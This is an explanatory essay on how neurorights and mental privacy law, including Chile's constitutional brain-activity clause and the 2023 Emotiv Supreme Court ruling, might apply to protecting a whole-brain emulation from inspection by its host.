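# Neurorights and mental privacy law as precedents for protecting whole-brain emulations from inspection

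## Whole-brain emulations and what it means to inspect one

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's mental functioning. The original is the biological person whose brain supplied the data, and the host is whoever runs the hardware. No human emulation exists, but the question of how the law should treat one has become easier to ask because legislatures in Chile and the United States have begun to enact neurorights, which are rights that specifically protect the brain and mind. One of these is mental privacy, which is roughly protection against others gaining access to one's mental states without permission. Lawmakers were thinking of headsets and implants. Mental privacy would be much harder to apply to an emulation, because its entire mind would be stored as data on the host's hardware, and the host might have a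 good reason to inspect that data, namely to find out whether the emulation is suffering.

### From a brain to a running model

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs of the thing it models, while an emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will most likely invent a memory if asked about a part of childhood the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. This matters for privacy because inspecting an emulation reveals what somebody remembers and wants, rather than just what is in their diary.

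To make an emulation, researchers first record how an animal's neurons behave while it perceives, decides and moves. They can map the brain only after the animal is dead. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Because the process destroys the tissue, an emulation made this way would not exist alongside a living original.

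Modellers then turn the map into equations. In the simplest approach, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, walks through, each neuron sums its inputs until it reaches a threshold and then fires. The connectome supplies a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition. Philip Shiu and colleagues, who published a model of the whole adult fly brain along these lines in 2024, set the strength of every connection to

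$$w_{ij} = c \cdot A_{ij}$$

with a single constant c for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. It's a crude recipe, and it recovered a surprising amount of the circuitry for feeding and grooming. But a count of synapses leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and what electrical properties each cell has.

It also leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, chemicals that can change the behaviour of whole circuits. Mandelbaum (2022) emphasises this gap in *Everything and More* because drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. If he is right, an emulation built from wiring alone could get a person's moods badly wrong, and moods are most of what a welfare inspection would assess.

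### How far the work has got

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had one since 1986. On 3 September 2026, an international consortium published the largest so far, which covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with the brain and nerve cord still connected through an intact neck. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers only a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest from a human is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

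SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a much bigger model, a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But its builders used the Allen Institute's general databases of cell types and connections, so the model doesn't appear to reproduce any one mouse whose memories it could expose.

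The boldest claim came in March 2026, when the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, the system feeds simulated taste or touch into the brain model, reads a few output neurons and sends the body simple commands such as "turn" or "groom". The body's controllers had already learned to imitate a fly's movements. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with a few rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

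Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and, with enough machine learning between the two, got the body to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. So a walking fly body is weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 emulation report, conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

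Eon acknowledges that its model largely omits learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger and arousal. These omissions matter more here than the argument over the word "upload", because an inspector could read every variable in the model and find nothing that corresponds to how the fly is doing. In September, after hobbyists had used the new male connectome to play video games, Mineault wrote bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

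Timelines vary by source. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he argues that new techniques have brought a full mouse connectome within reach for about $100 million and five years of work, whereas a 2023 estimate put the proofreading alone at $7–21 billion. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades, but it describes the same report, so it adds little independent support. A Stanford initiative aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin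 of human* (2026) notes doubts about the project's feasibility and use. A model that only learned to match such data would count as a simulation under the definitions above, however good the match.

### What a skull keeps in

Neuroscientists cannot record all the activity of a living brain, even a tiny one. No method has captured more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons and spikes. The closest attempts reach about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, but are usually too slow to detect individual spikes. In mice, the record is around a million neurons, roughly one percent of the brain. Researchers record human brains at this resolution only in clinical settings, and only in tiny volumes. Brain scanners cover the whole brain but cannot distinguish individual neurons. People therefore learn about one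 another's minds mostly from speech and behaviour, which the other person has a fair amount of control over.

An emulation has no such barrier. To compute the emulation's next state, the computer must hold the current value of every variable in memory, and whoever administers the computer can ordinarily read that memory. Preserving Hope counts this as one of the scientific attractions of a true upload, because a researcher could "peer inside". Mental privacy would have to come from engineering or law, because the default is full access.

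Storing the data is harder than reading it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Saving even one petabyte every second would fill about 86 exabytes a day, so a host would presumably compress the data heavily or store only what had changed.

A host could also read an emulation's data without understanding it. Mandelbaum explains that emulation is appealing partly because engineers could copy a brain without first working out how it produces thought. He observes that researchers still have little idea what the worm's connections do, decades after mapping them, though this is somewhat harsh given that worm models now reproduce basic behaviours. A host might therefore hold a complete record of someone's mind for years before anyone could tell what the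 person had been thinking. This delay offers limited protection, since a decoder built later would also work on the old logs.

### Ana and her host

An invented case helps compare very different laws on the same questions. Ana, a competent adult, consented to a scan that ended her biological life. Her emulation now runs on a company's servers. The company logs her full state every second, and a public welfare agency wants access to the logs to check that she isn't suffering. Using Ana's name for the emulation is only a convenience. Whether it is legally Ana, or a legal person at all, is a separate question. The case also leaves open whether her consent to the scan covered the logging.

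Inspection means reading Ana's stored or running state from outside, and it can happen at three levels. The raw state is the simulated neural variables themselves, such as the voltage of one neuron in her amygdala at 14:03:07 and the same reading for about 86 billion others. A welfare indicator reduces these variables to a summary score, such as distress at 8 out of 10. Decoded content is what she is thinking about, such as a quarrel with her sister that she is going over.

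Anyone with the raw state and a good enough decoder can work out both the distress score and the quarrel, but nobody can recover the quarrel from a score of 8. An agency that received only distress scores would therefore learn little about Ana's thoughts. However, whoever computes the scores needs access to much more revealing data.

Besides reading Ana, the company could copy, pause or edit her. Copying would create a second emulation that woke up with the same memories. If the company paused her, she might never notice without an outside clock. Editing could remove a memory or lift her mood. Editing concerns mental integrity, which is protection against harmful or unauthorised alteration of one's mind, whereas a host could violate Ana's privacy completely without altering her.

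Reading and copying are much harder to separate. A complete record of an emulation's raw state is also a saved copy of the emulation. Anyone with such a record of Ana, suitable hardware and the model's software could start another Ana, and the company's log holds 86,400 of these records for each day she runs. Unlike permission to see a distress score, permission to "only read" the raw state would in practice give the reader the means to copy her.

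### What kind of law, and what kind of precedent

The laws that might help Ana differ in force. A constitutional right ranks above ordinary legislation, and in many countries courts can set aside statutes or official acts that breach it. However, its wording tends to be broad, and it often constrains the authorities more directly than it does private companies. A statute usually defines its terms, so Ana's case could depend on whether a server log fits a definition written for headsets. A court precedent is a ruling on particular facts. In common-law countries such as England, lower courts must follow a higher court's ruling in relevantly similar cases. In Chile, a civil-law country, a judgment formally binds only the parties, though later judges may find its reasoning persuasive. Soft law consists of international standards that guide governments without binding them, and Ana could not normally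 win a case on soft law alone.

None of these is strictly a precedent for emulations, because there has been no human emulation for a court to rule on and the legislators had biological people in mind. "Precedent" here mostly means analogy. If a legislature protected brain data for a reason that applies equally to Ana's logs, consistency counts in favour of protecting the logs. How much it counts depends on the reason, and on whether the law rests on an unstated assumption about biological people that isn't true of her.

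### If nobody is there

Ana's case assumes that her emulation is conscious and can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Mandelbaum sorts the main theories of consciousness by what they imply for emulation. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it becomes conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both describe consciousness by what the mind does, not what it is made of, so a computer that did the same things could be conscious. The biological theory, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block, holds that the specific machinery of neurons is essential, so even a perfect functional copy of Ana might feel nothing. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse this theory, but he considers it still viable, and no experiment has settled the matter.

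If the biological theory is true, an emulation feels nothing, so the welfare agency has no one to protect and a distress score of 8 describes only the state of software. Mandelbaum suspects the emulation would also lack desires and beliefs, because desire seems to involve feeling, and many theories hold that a creature with no desires has no beliefs. An emulation without feelings, desires or beliefs would have no mind to keep private. Its logs would still contain the dead woman's memories, including whatever her sister told her in confidence, so her family and friends would still have interests at stake, as they do with a diary or a medical file.

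An emulation might have beliefs and plans but no feelings. It might still have some claim to mental privacy, depending on what mental privacy is for, but nobody could justify reading its mind on the ground that it might be in pain.

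## What mental privacy protects

Whether Ana has a claim to mental privacy depends on why anybody has one. That reason is hard to establish because people who write about neurorights often mean different things by the same words. *Minding Rights* (2023), which tries to set out a minimal shared vocabulary, points out that many discussions leave their philosophical assumptions unstated or rest on assumptions that conflict.

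### Reading a mind and changing it

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed a human right to mental privacy that would protect people against illegitimate access to their brain information and against its indiscriminate leakage across digital networks. They wanted it to cover information that people don't consciously control, and records as well as brains. Someone who opens a stored brain recording without permission can violate a person's mental privacy even if that person is absent.

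Ienca and Andorno also described the "inception problem". Traditional privacy rules protect information that exists apart from the person it describes, such as a bank statement. Brain data are harder to separate from the neural activity that produces them, so the two argued that the law must protect the source as well as the record. This argument is slightly strained for a headset, since a recording of someone's brainwaves isn't a piece of her brain, but it applies literally to Ana because a full record of her state is a saved copy of her.

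The Morningside Group, experts led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, went further, proposing from 2017 onwards that brain data be collected only from people who had explicitly opted in, and that its sale be forbidden even with consent. Under this approach, as Wajnerman Paz explains in *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* (2021), people could donate their brain data for altruistic purposes, much as they can donate a kidney but not sell one. Wajnerman Paz describes mental privacy as control over access to our neural data and to what analysis of it reveals about our mental states.

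Information about Ana's mental states might not count as neural data, so a right over neural data might not protect her at all. Ienca has since used "neuroprivacy" for the protection of neural data, and "mental privacy" for the protection of mental information, however it is collected or inferred. A right over mental information would protect Ana, along with anyone whose depression can be inferred from their phone.

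Several neighbouring rights also concern the mind, and Ana's company could breach each of them in a different way.

| Right | What it protects against | How the company might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Access to her mental states without permission | It reads that she is angry with her sister |
| Mental integrity | Harmful or unauthorised alteration of her mind | It edits out the anger |
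| Cognitive liberty | Loss of control over her own mental processes | It forces her to use a mood regulator that she has refused |
| Freedom of thought | Coercion or punishment over what she thinks | It pauses her whenever she thinks badly of the company |
| Data protection | Unfair or excessive handling of information about her | It keeps her logs for longer than it needs them |

A writer for Discover found Ienca and Andorno's scheme of four rights overcomplicated and reduced it to two terms from computing. Mental privacy limits "read access" to the brain, and the other three rights (cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity) limit "write access". Both terms apply literally to Ana, since the company's administrators would set her read and write permissions. Cognitive liberty is broader than either term, though. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces it to work from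 the early 2000s that defined it as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". Taken literally, "electrochemical" excludes Ana, although nobody chose the word with emulations in mind.

The boundary between mental privacy and freedom of thought has the largest practical consequences. International human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute, but it lets the authorities limit ordinary privacy if the limit is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate purpose. Ienca and Andorno lean towards treating mental privacy like ordinary privacy. They contrast their position with that of the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who wanted the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy", even against a court order. Ana has no skull, so Wolpe's boundary can't be applied to her as stated. *Mental privacy* (2025) comes close to Wolpe's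 view with a different argument: if thought is inviolable, so are the data from which others could infer it.

That inference would also give diaries absolute protection, since a diary lets others infer thoughts, yet courts in many countries can order a search that turns one up. Under the absolute view, the welfare agency's request to read Ana would fail however badly she was suffering. If mental privacy has exceptions, somebody has to decide what they are.

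*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) proposes a compromise under the European Convention on Human Rights. It treats neural data as sensitive personal information, comparable to DNA and protected by the right to private life. Freedom of thought also applies once someone interprets the data to infer what a person intends or is withholding. Under this scheme, Ana's raw state would be a privacy matter, while the quarrel with her sister would also involve freedom of thought. A distress score would be hard to place in either category. The distinction would also be thin in practice, because a good decoder would let the company interpret the raw state instantly.

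### Why keep a mind closed?

The literature gives four main grounds for the right: control over self-disclosure, room to form thoughts freely, protection from people with power over you, and personal identity. Ana is a fairly easy case for all four because she remembers having a private mind. Someone who never had one is a better test. Suppose a host emulated a newborn's brain, and the child, Teo, grew up on the host's servers among staff who could read all his thoughts. He has always known this, and he has never kept a secret.

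**Control over self-disclosure.** The privacy theorist Alan Westin described privacy as our claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about us. According to Wajnerman Paz, we do this by noticing a thought, considering what it would mean to a listener, and then deciding whether to share it. Technological mind reading bypasses this filter, so it exposes even the thoughts a person has decided to withhold. Ana can still choose which thoughts to share with her sister, but that doesn't stop the company from reading the ones she withholds.

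Teo never learned to withhold anything, but he may still have an interest in being able to. A child who has grown up locked in a house has an interest in going outside, even if she has never thought of wanting to. This comparison works only if control over disclosure is good for any mind, not just for minds that grew up with it. Lippert-Rasmussen gives a reason to doubt this in *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity*. He thinks intimacy might survive complete transparency, because people could still choose which of the things they know about each other to acknowledge openly. For instance, a whole office may know about a colleague's divorce, while only one friend gets to talk to him about it. If that is right, Teo could have close friends without having any secrets. But this kind of intimacy is most attractive where everyone is equally readable, and Teo can't read the staff.

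**Room to form thoughts.** The University of Oxford's *Do we need mental privacy?* quotes the historian John Bagnall Bury on the saying that thought is free. Bury wrote that nobody can stop a man from thinking whatever he chooses, so long as he conceals what he thinks. Concealment gives people time to try out a disloyal or stupid idea and then drop it. Rainey (2025), in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, describes a feared chilling effect, in which your sense of yourself might shrink if other people could take your private thoughts, possibly out of context.

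Direct evidence is scarce because no one can yet read thoughts well enough to run the experiment. The closest evidence comes from a study of surveillance at home, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012). Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues put video cameras with microphones into ten volunteer households and logged their use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVDs and customer cards. The twelve participants reported on their experience every month and gave interviews at six and twelve months, according to Aalto University's summary, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012).

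The surveillance made all but one of the participants annoyed, concerned, anxious or even angry. One household left after six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. But a standardised scale showed no harm as severe as depression or alcoholism, and their reactions levelled off after about three months. Computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did, which surprised the researchers, so Ana might well mind a silent log of her state even if nobody seemed to be looking at it.

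The researchers attributed the levelling-off to changes in behaviour, though a host might take it as a sign that people get used to being watched. Almost all the participants had changed their habits to control what the system could detect. Some hid activities from the sensors, and some moved them out of the home. An unexpected social event could easily disrupt these arrangements. The participants seem to have grown more comfortable partly because they had regained some privacy. Ana can't go anywhere that the log doesn't reach. She could only steer her thoughts away from subjects she didn't want recorded, which is the kind of inhibition that privacy is supposed to prevent.

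Twelve people who answered an internet advertisement can't show how common such reactions are, and anyone who volunteers for cameras at home probably minds them less than most. The researchers also recorded what people did, not what they thought. Their results apply to Ana only by analogy, and hardly apply to Teo at all. Teo may think freely in front of his audience, or the audience may have shaped every opinion he holds, and no unwatched version of him exists for comparison.

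**Protection from the powerful.** People with access to your neural data may use it against you. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023) gives the examples of inferring your preferences and manipulating you more effectively than an advertiser can, or restricting your access to insurance or employment. Ana's company has more power over her than any insurer has over a customer. It can pause, copy or edit her, and it could learn by reading her mind which edit would make her stop complaining. It would also know if she decided to ask a court to move her to another host, even before she told her lawyer.

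All of this applies to Teo, even though he has never had a secret, and regardless of whether he minds being read or has anything like a human social life. That makes protection from power the strongest of the four grounds. Its weakness is that it treats privacy purely as a means. If some system could reliably stop people from misusing what they read, little of this ground would remain, but such a system is unlikely to work when the reader owns the hardware.

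**Personal identity.** Wajnerman Paz's own proposal combines two theories. The psychologist Irwin Altman described privacy as regulating a boundary, which people open and close to get the amount of contact they want, and he thought its main function was to help people understand themselves. Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker, drawing on Françoise Baylis, hold that people create their practical identities (their defining beliefs, values and motives) by telling stories about themselves. Others accept, dispute or reinterpret these stories, and an identity settles when their view and the person's own reach a temporary balance. Wajnerman Paz argues that this negotiation requires control over what one lets out and takes in. Mental privacy is that control, so violating it can interfere with how a person forms her identity.

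Ana will have more of this negotiating to do than most people, because some people around her will doubt that she is Ana. Suppose she tells her sister that she has forgiven her, while the company's decoder detects a lot of resentment. Ana may be in the middle of becoming someone who has forgiven her sister, and a leaked reading could settle her family's view of her as someone who hasn't. If the company keeps the reading to itself, the negotiation continues undisturbed. The identity ground is therefore a stronger objection to leaks into Ana's relationships than to inspection itself.

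It is shakier still for Teo. He presumably has an identity, and he formed it among people who never had to take his word for anything. Wajnerman Paz's account implies that something went wrong in that process, but it doesn't rule out that this might just be an unfamiliar way of becoming a person.

### From interests to a claim

The argument for an emulation's claim to mental privacy can now run as follows.

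1. Mental privacy protects certain interests: control over disclosure, room to think, safety from the powerful and a say in who one is.
2. If a being has such an interest, others have a moral reason to respect it, whatever the being's material.
3. An emulation could have at least some of these interests.
4. So an emulation could have a moral claim to mental privacy.

The conclusion depends on the emulation having a mind. An emulation with plans but no feelings could still want to keep its plans from the host, so the ground based on power may still apply even if it can't suffer. The conclusion also supports only a moral claim, which isn't yet a legal right and can lose to a stronger claim, possibly including Ana's own interest in relief from pain.

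Animals are a useful test of the objection that privacy is only a human concern, tied to human manners and embarrassment. In 2016, the naturalist David Attenborough called for zoos to consider replacing glass panels with peepholes out of respect for the animals' privacy (Klein Käfer, Mills and Nagai 2026). The philosopher Angie Pepper has since offered an argument for taking him seriously.

Pepper (2020) argues in *Glass Panels and Peepholes* that the human right to privacy protects our interest in shaping different kinds of relationship by controlling how we present ourselves, so that a boss and a lover see different sides of the same person. She cites empirical research to show that many sentient animals share this interest, and concludes that they have a right to privacy against us, which we can violate even if they don't know we are watching. In *Why it's Wrong to Spy on Animals*, she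 allows that wildlife cameras may be permissible if they are necessary to protect the animals' lives and health, but not for fun or education. In *The Case for Animal Privacy in the Design of Technologically Supported Environments*, Paci, Mancini and Nuseibeh (2022) address the question to designers of interactive technology for animals, whose work is somewhat closer to Ana's situation than a zoo is.

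If Pepper is right, a being can have an interest in privacy without human biology or a human social world. Ana has a human mind and human relatives, so she easily qualifies. It is less clear that Teo does, because Pepper's case rests on animals that manage what others see of them, and Teo has never done this. *Why not look at animals?* discusses the philosopher Lori Gruen's view that people can violate an animal's dignity whether or not the animal cares about it. Dignity of this kind would protect Teo, but it would need a separate argument because it wouldn't rest on any interest of his.

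### Objections from the host

The company might say that it didn't breach Ana's mental privacy, because her state was already stored on its own servers and it didn't have to break into her mind to see it.

The company has to hold the data, but it doesn't have to look at it, just as a surgeon has to open a patient's abdomen but may not invite friends in to see. Ienca and Andorno count access to a database of brain recordings as a possible violation even if no one intrudes on anybody's neural activity, and their reasoning applies here too. Ana's and Teo's expectations of privacy can't settle what the company owes them, because the company largely shapes those expectations. If it could defend itself by arguing that Ana couldn't reasonably have expected privacy on its servers, it could abolish her rights by announcing that it reads everyone, and Teo's by never letting him expect privacy.

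A better objection is that these interests only make sense within a human social life. This is partly true. The identity ground depends on other people who accept or dispute one's story, and self-disclosure requires someone to disclose to. An emulation whose only contact was its host would have much less use for either. But its relationship with the host would be very unequal, and isolation makes the power ground stronger, because there would be no sister to notice if the host began to edit the emulation.

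The company's last argument is that reading without use does no harm. If Ana knows about the reading, the Helsinki results suggest otherwise, since the monitoring itself distressed participants, regardless of what the researchers did with the recordings. If she doesn't know, and nobody ever acts on what they learn, it's hard to identify any effect on her life. Pepper would say that the company still wrongs her, and most people seem to think the same of an undetected peeping Tom. The comparison won't persuade those who think that every wrong must make someone's life go worse.

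Even on their view, the company has to show that the reading will go unused, and its logs will outlast its current managers and their promises. The objection has force where no person reads anything. If a program computes Ana's distress score inside a sealed system and deletes its inputs, no one has learned about the quarrel, and it is doubtful that anyone has invaded her privacy in that respect, though whoever receives the score still learns how she feels.

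### Is mind reading a special wrong?

Some philosophers doubt that violating mental privacy is a distinct wrong. Ryberg (2017), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, starts by noting that people read one another's minds all the time. They see from your face that you are bored, or from a pause that you are lying, and we usually find this morally unproblematic. Anyone who objects to doing it with a machine has to explain what makes that different. Ryberg considers whether the machine's access is more direct or more reliable, whether its target loses control, and whether it yields more information, and he argues that none of these explains the difference.

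Ryberg's argument is quite persuasive for today's brain scanners, since a spouse of thirty years probably knows more about your mind than any of them could find out. Ana's host is a harder case for Ryberg because the differences in control and quantity are enormous. People who suspect that others are reading their faces can look away or leave the room, and they can usually read the others' faces in return. Ana can do none of this, and a log of her entire state holds more than any spouse could observe. A defender of Ryberg could answer that these are still only differences in degree, but the law often acts on such differences. Even if mind reading is no special kind of wrong, reading Ana's mind could still be wrong because it gives the company more power over someone who can't leave.

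Rainey doubts whether anyone can read a mind from a brain at all. He draws on externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the thinker's head. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which Rainey retells with gold, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the metal its people call "gold" has a different structure. Someone carried there overnight could be wrong about what her gold ring has in common with the local gold, though nothing in her head has changed. Tyler Burge made a similar point about words such as "arthritis", whose meaning depends on how a community uses them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can form part of someone's memory if she relies on it in the right way.

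If any of this is right, brain data alone can't settle what someone is thinking. Rainey concludes that the machines predict mental states from correlations rather than reading them, which fairly describes the experiments so far. In one experiment that Ienca and Andorno cite, volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers inferred the choice from brain scans with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

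Externalism protects Ana less than it protects people with biological brains. If she lives in a simulated environment, the company also stores her surroundings, conversations and notebooks, so it has much of the context that a brain scanner lacks. Information can also be private even if understanding it requires context. A stranger would need to know who "M." is to make sense of a diary, but still shouldn't read it.

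Rainey does identify a harm that closely fits Ana's case. He fears that people will trust data about a person over her own perspective. For example, Ana might say that she is grieving and wants to be left alone, and the welfare agency might consider only her distress score of 8. Rainey thinks data regulation can deal with this problem without new neurorights.

Other critics accept that people need mental privacy but object that neurorights single out brains arbitrarily. Typing patterns can reveal early Parkinson's disease, and a browsing history may reveal more about someone's state of mind than a consumer headset does. If the wrong is accessing a person's mental life without permission, the method shouldn't matter. In *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* (2024), López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnár-Gábor reject outright scepticism about mental privacy,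 but they concede that even if neural data are unique, protecting people from misuse of those data may not require new strategies. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to create new rights or reinterpret old ones. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) observes that scholars on both sides generally agree on which personal interests deserve protection.

The charge of arbitrariness helps Ana's moral claim. A right against unwanted access to one's mental life would cover her directly. Because she has no biological brain, a right based on what is special about brains would include her only by resemblance, if at all. But the charge also makes the new neural-data laws less reliable as precedents. If legislators protected brain data because they thought brains were special, a court could follow their reasoning and still leave Ana's logs unprotected.

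## Chile's protection of brain activity and the Emotiv ruling

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court gave what seems to be the world's first judgment on data from a consumer brain headset. Chile is therefore an obvious place to look for a right that covers Ana's logs, but the Chilean text refers to the brain, and Ana doesn't have one.

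### What Congress added

Article 19 of the Chilean constitution lists rights by number. No. 1 protects life and physical and psychic integrity, and No. 4 protects private life and, since 2018, personal data. In October 2021, Law 21.383 added a paragraph to No. 1 that requires science and technology to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The paragraph also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to "specially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it", according to the English summary in Pino Pino's *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (2025).

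The original proposal was much more ambitious than the text Congress adopted. In 2020, five senators drawing on Rafael Yuste's work proposed five separate neurorights, including mental privacy and free will, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026). Congress had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts", and it settled on the narrower text. The Senate approved the details by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies backed the reform by 143 to none, with one abstention. This consensus worries Belisario and colleagues, who think it hid the lack of any real debate. If they are right, a judge would find little evidence of what the legislators meant by "brain activity".

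The clause protects both brain activity, which is a process in someone's body, and the information measured or worked out from it, because people can interfere with either one alone. A company that stimulated a customer's brain to lift her mood would interfere with the activity even if it recorded nothing, while one that opened an old recording would interfere only with the information. Covering both is roughly what Ienca and Andorno had proposed.

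Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the second phrase also covers more than the raw signal. For a person with a biological brain, it would most naturally cover all three levels of reading, from raw state to decoded content. But the clause doesn't specify how far the protection extends once software has turned a signal into a score or a profile, or which authority should supervise the result.

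### The senator's headset

Guido Girardi, a physician and former president of the Senate who co-wrote the clause, brought the case that tested it. He had bought an Insight online, a wireless headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. Its sensors pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and Emotiv's software interprets the signal as levels of stress or relaxation, or as simple mental commands such as "push" and "pull".

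Girardi created an account, accepted the terms, installed the software and accepted the terms again. He chose the free licence. According to Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, only a paid PRO account allowed users to export their recordings, so he couldn't download his brain data from Emotiv's cloud.

He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete the data and to stop sales in Chile until the company changed its privacy policy. He complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed their account, and that somebody might hack the data, sell them or work out whose they were. He didn't claim that any of this had happened to him. Emotiv replied that he had consented at every step and could withdraw his consent at any time. It added that its research data were anonymous, which would put them outside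 Chile's data-protection law.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim on 24 May 2023. It treated the dispute as a matter of contract and personal data. Girardi had agreed to the terms. The dangers he described were hypothetical, and the constitutional action he had used (the *recurso de protección*) requires a concrete threat to a particular person. The judges still ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to do so.

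The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 9 August 2023 and found a violation of both No. 1 and No. 4. Accounts differ over what the violation was. Stanford Law School, following the judiciary's official summary, describes it as the sale of the device and the storage of Girardi's data. The passage that Pino Pino quotes from the judgment itself concerns selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and before the health authority had assessed it. The quoted passage is better evidence than the summary, but it helps Ana less, because a ruling against unassessed products would hardly affect her logs, whereas a ruling against storage would bear directly on them.

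The court ordered Emotiv to delete, without further procedure, everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. It also ordered the public health institute and the customs service to examine the headset and make sure that its sale and the handling of its data complied with the law.

The court's conclusion about consent may help Ana more than either order. The court relied on Law 20.120, which governs scientific research on human beings, and held that agreeing to terms as a consumer doesn't amount to agreeing to research. Research needs separate, express consent, even if the company has anonymised the data. By the same reasoning, Ana's agreement to be scanned and run wouldn't let the company study her logs. Belisario and colleagues object that the court never explained how a statute written for research subjects applies to a company like Emotiv, or why it preferred that statute to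 the data-protection law already in force. The objection is fair, and a later court that took it seriously could decline to follow the reasoning, since the judgment binds only Girardi and Emotiv.

The order to the health institute had little effect. The institute had already reported on the headset to the lower court, which concluded that Insight needed only a customs certificate for import, not health registration. In 2024 the institute reviewed Insight again and decided it wasn't a medical device. Chile's rules classify a product by its intended purpose, and Emotiv marketed Insight for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment. So the Supreme Court had sent the headset to a regulator with no ordinary power over it. Medical-device regulation probably wouldn't protect Ana's logs either. A monitor built to detect and relieve her distress might count as medical, but the rules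 mostly cover whether a product is safe and works, which leaves open whether anyone should be reading her.

### Would ordinary law have done the same?

Pino Pino argues that this was a data-protection case about an unusual device, not a neurorights case. The Supreme Court quoted the new paragraph and called it a direct mandate of protection, but never interpreted it or used it to decide anything. In his view, a customer who wanted his recordings erased could have asked the company.

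Belisario and colleagues argue more broadly that the clause is redundant. Before 2021, the constitution protected psychic integrity, private life, personal data and freedom of conscience. Statutes regulated biomedical research and informed consent in health care, and the 1999 data-protection law gave extra protection to sensitive information. They argue that a new way of invading privacy doesn't call for a new right, any more than a new weapon changes the right to life. They regard the lawsuit as staged to lend legitimacy to a pending bill, and they note that Girardi knowingly accepted the risks he complained of, so he was hardly a vulnerable consumer.

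The facts of the case make the critics' argument hard to rebut. Girardi had already won the deletion of his data from the court that rejected his constitutional claim. The Supreme Court added an official review and a finding that Emotiv had violated his rights, and the review ended with the health institute saying it had no jurisdiction.

Defenders of the clause have stronger arguments that don't depend on Girardi. Stanford Law School accepts that ordinary law could have supported the deletion, but argues that the clause gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues add that data-protection law focuses on specific, isolated data and overlooks information later inferred from them. But they also note that the European Union's Court of Justice counts any information about an identifiable individual as personal data. This weakens their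 point, because a stress score attached to Girardi's account would surely qualify.

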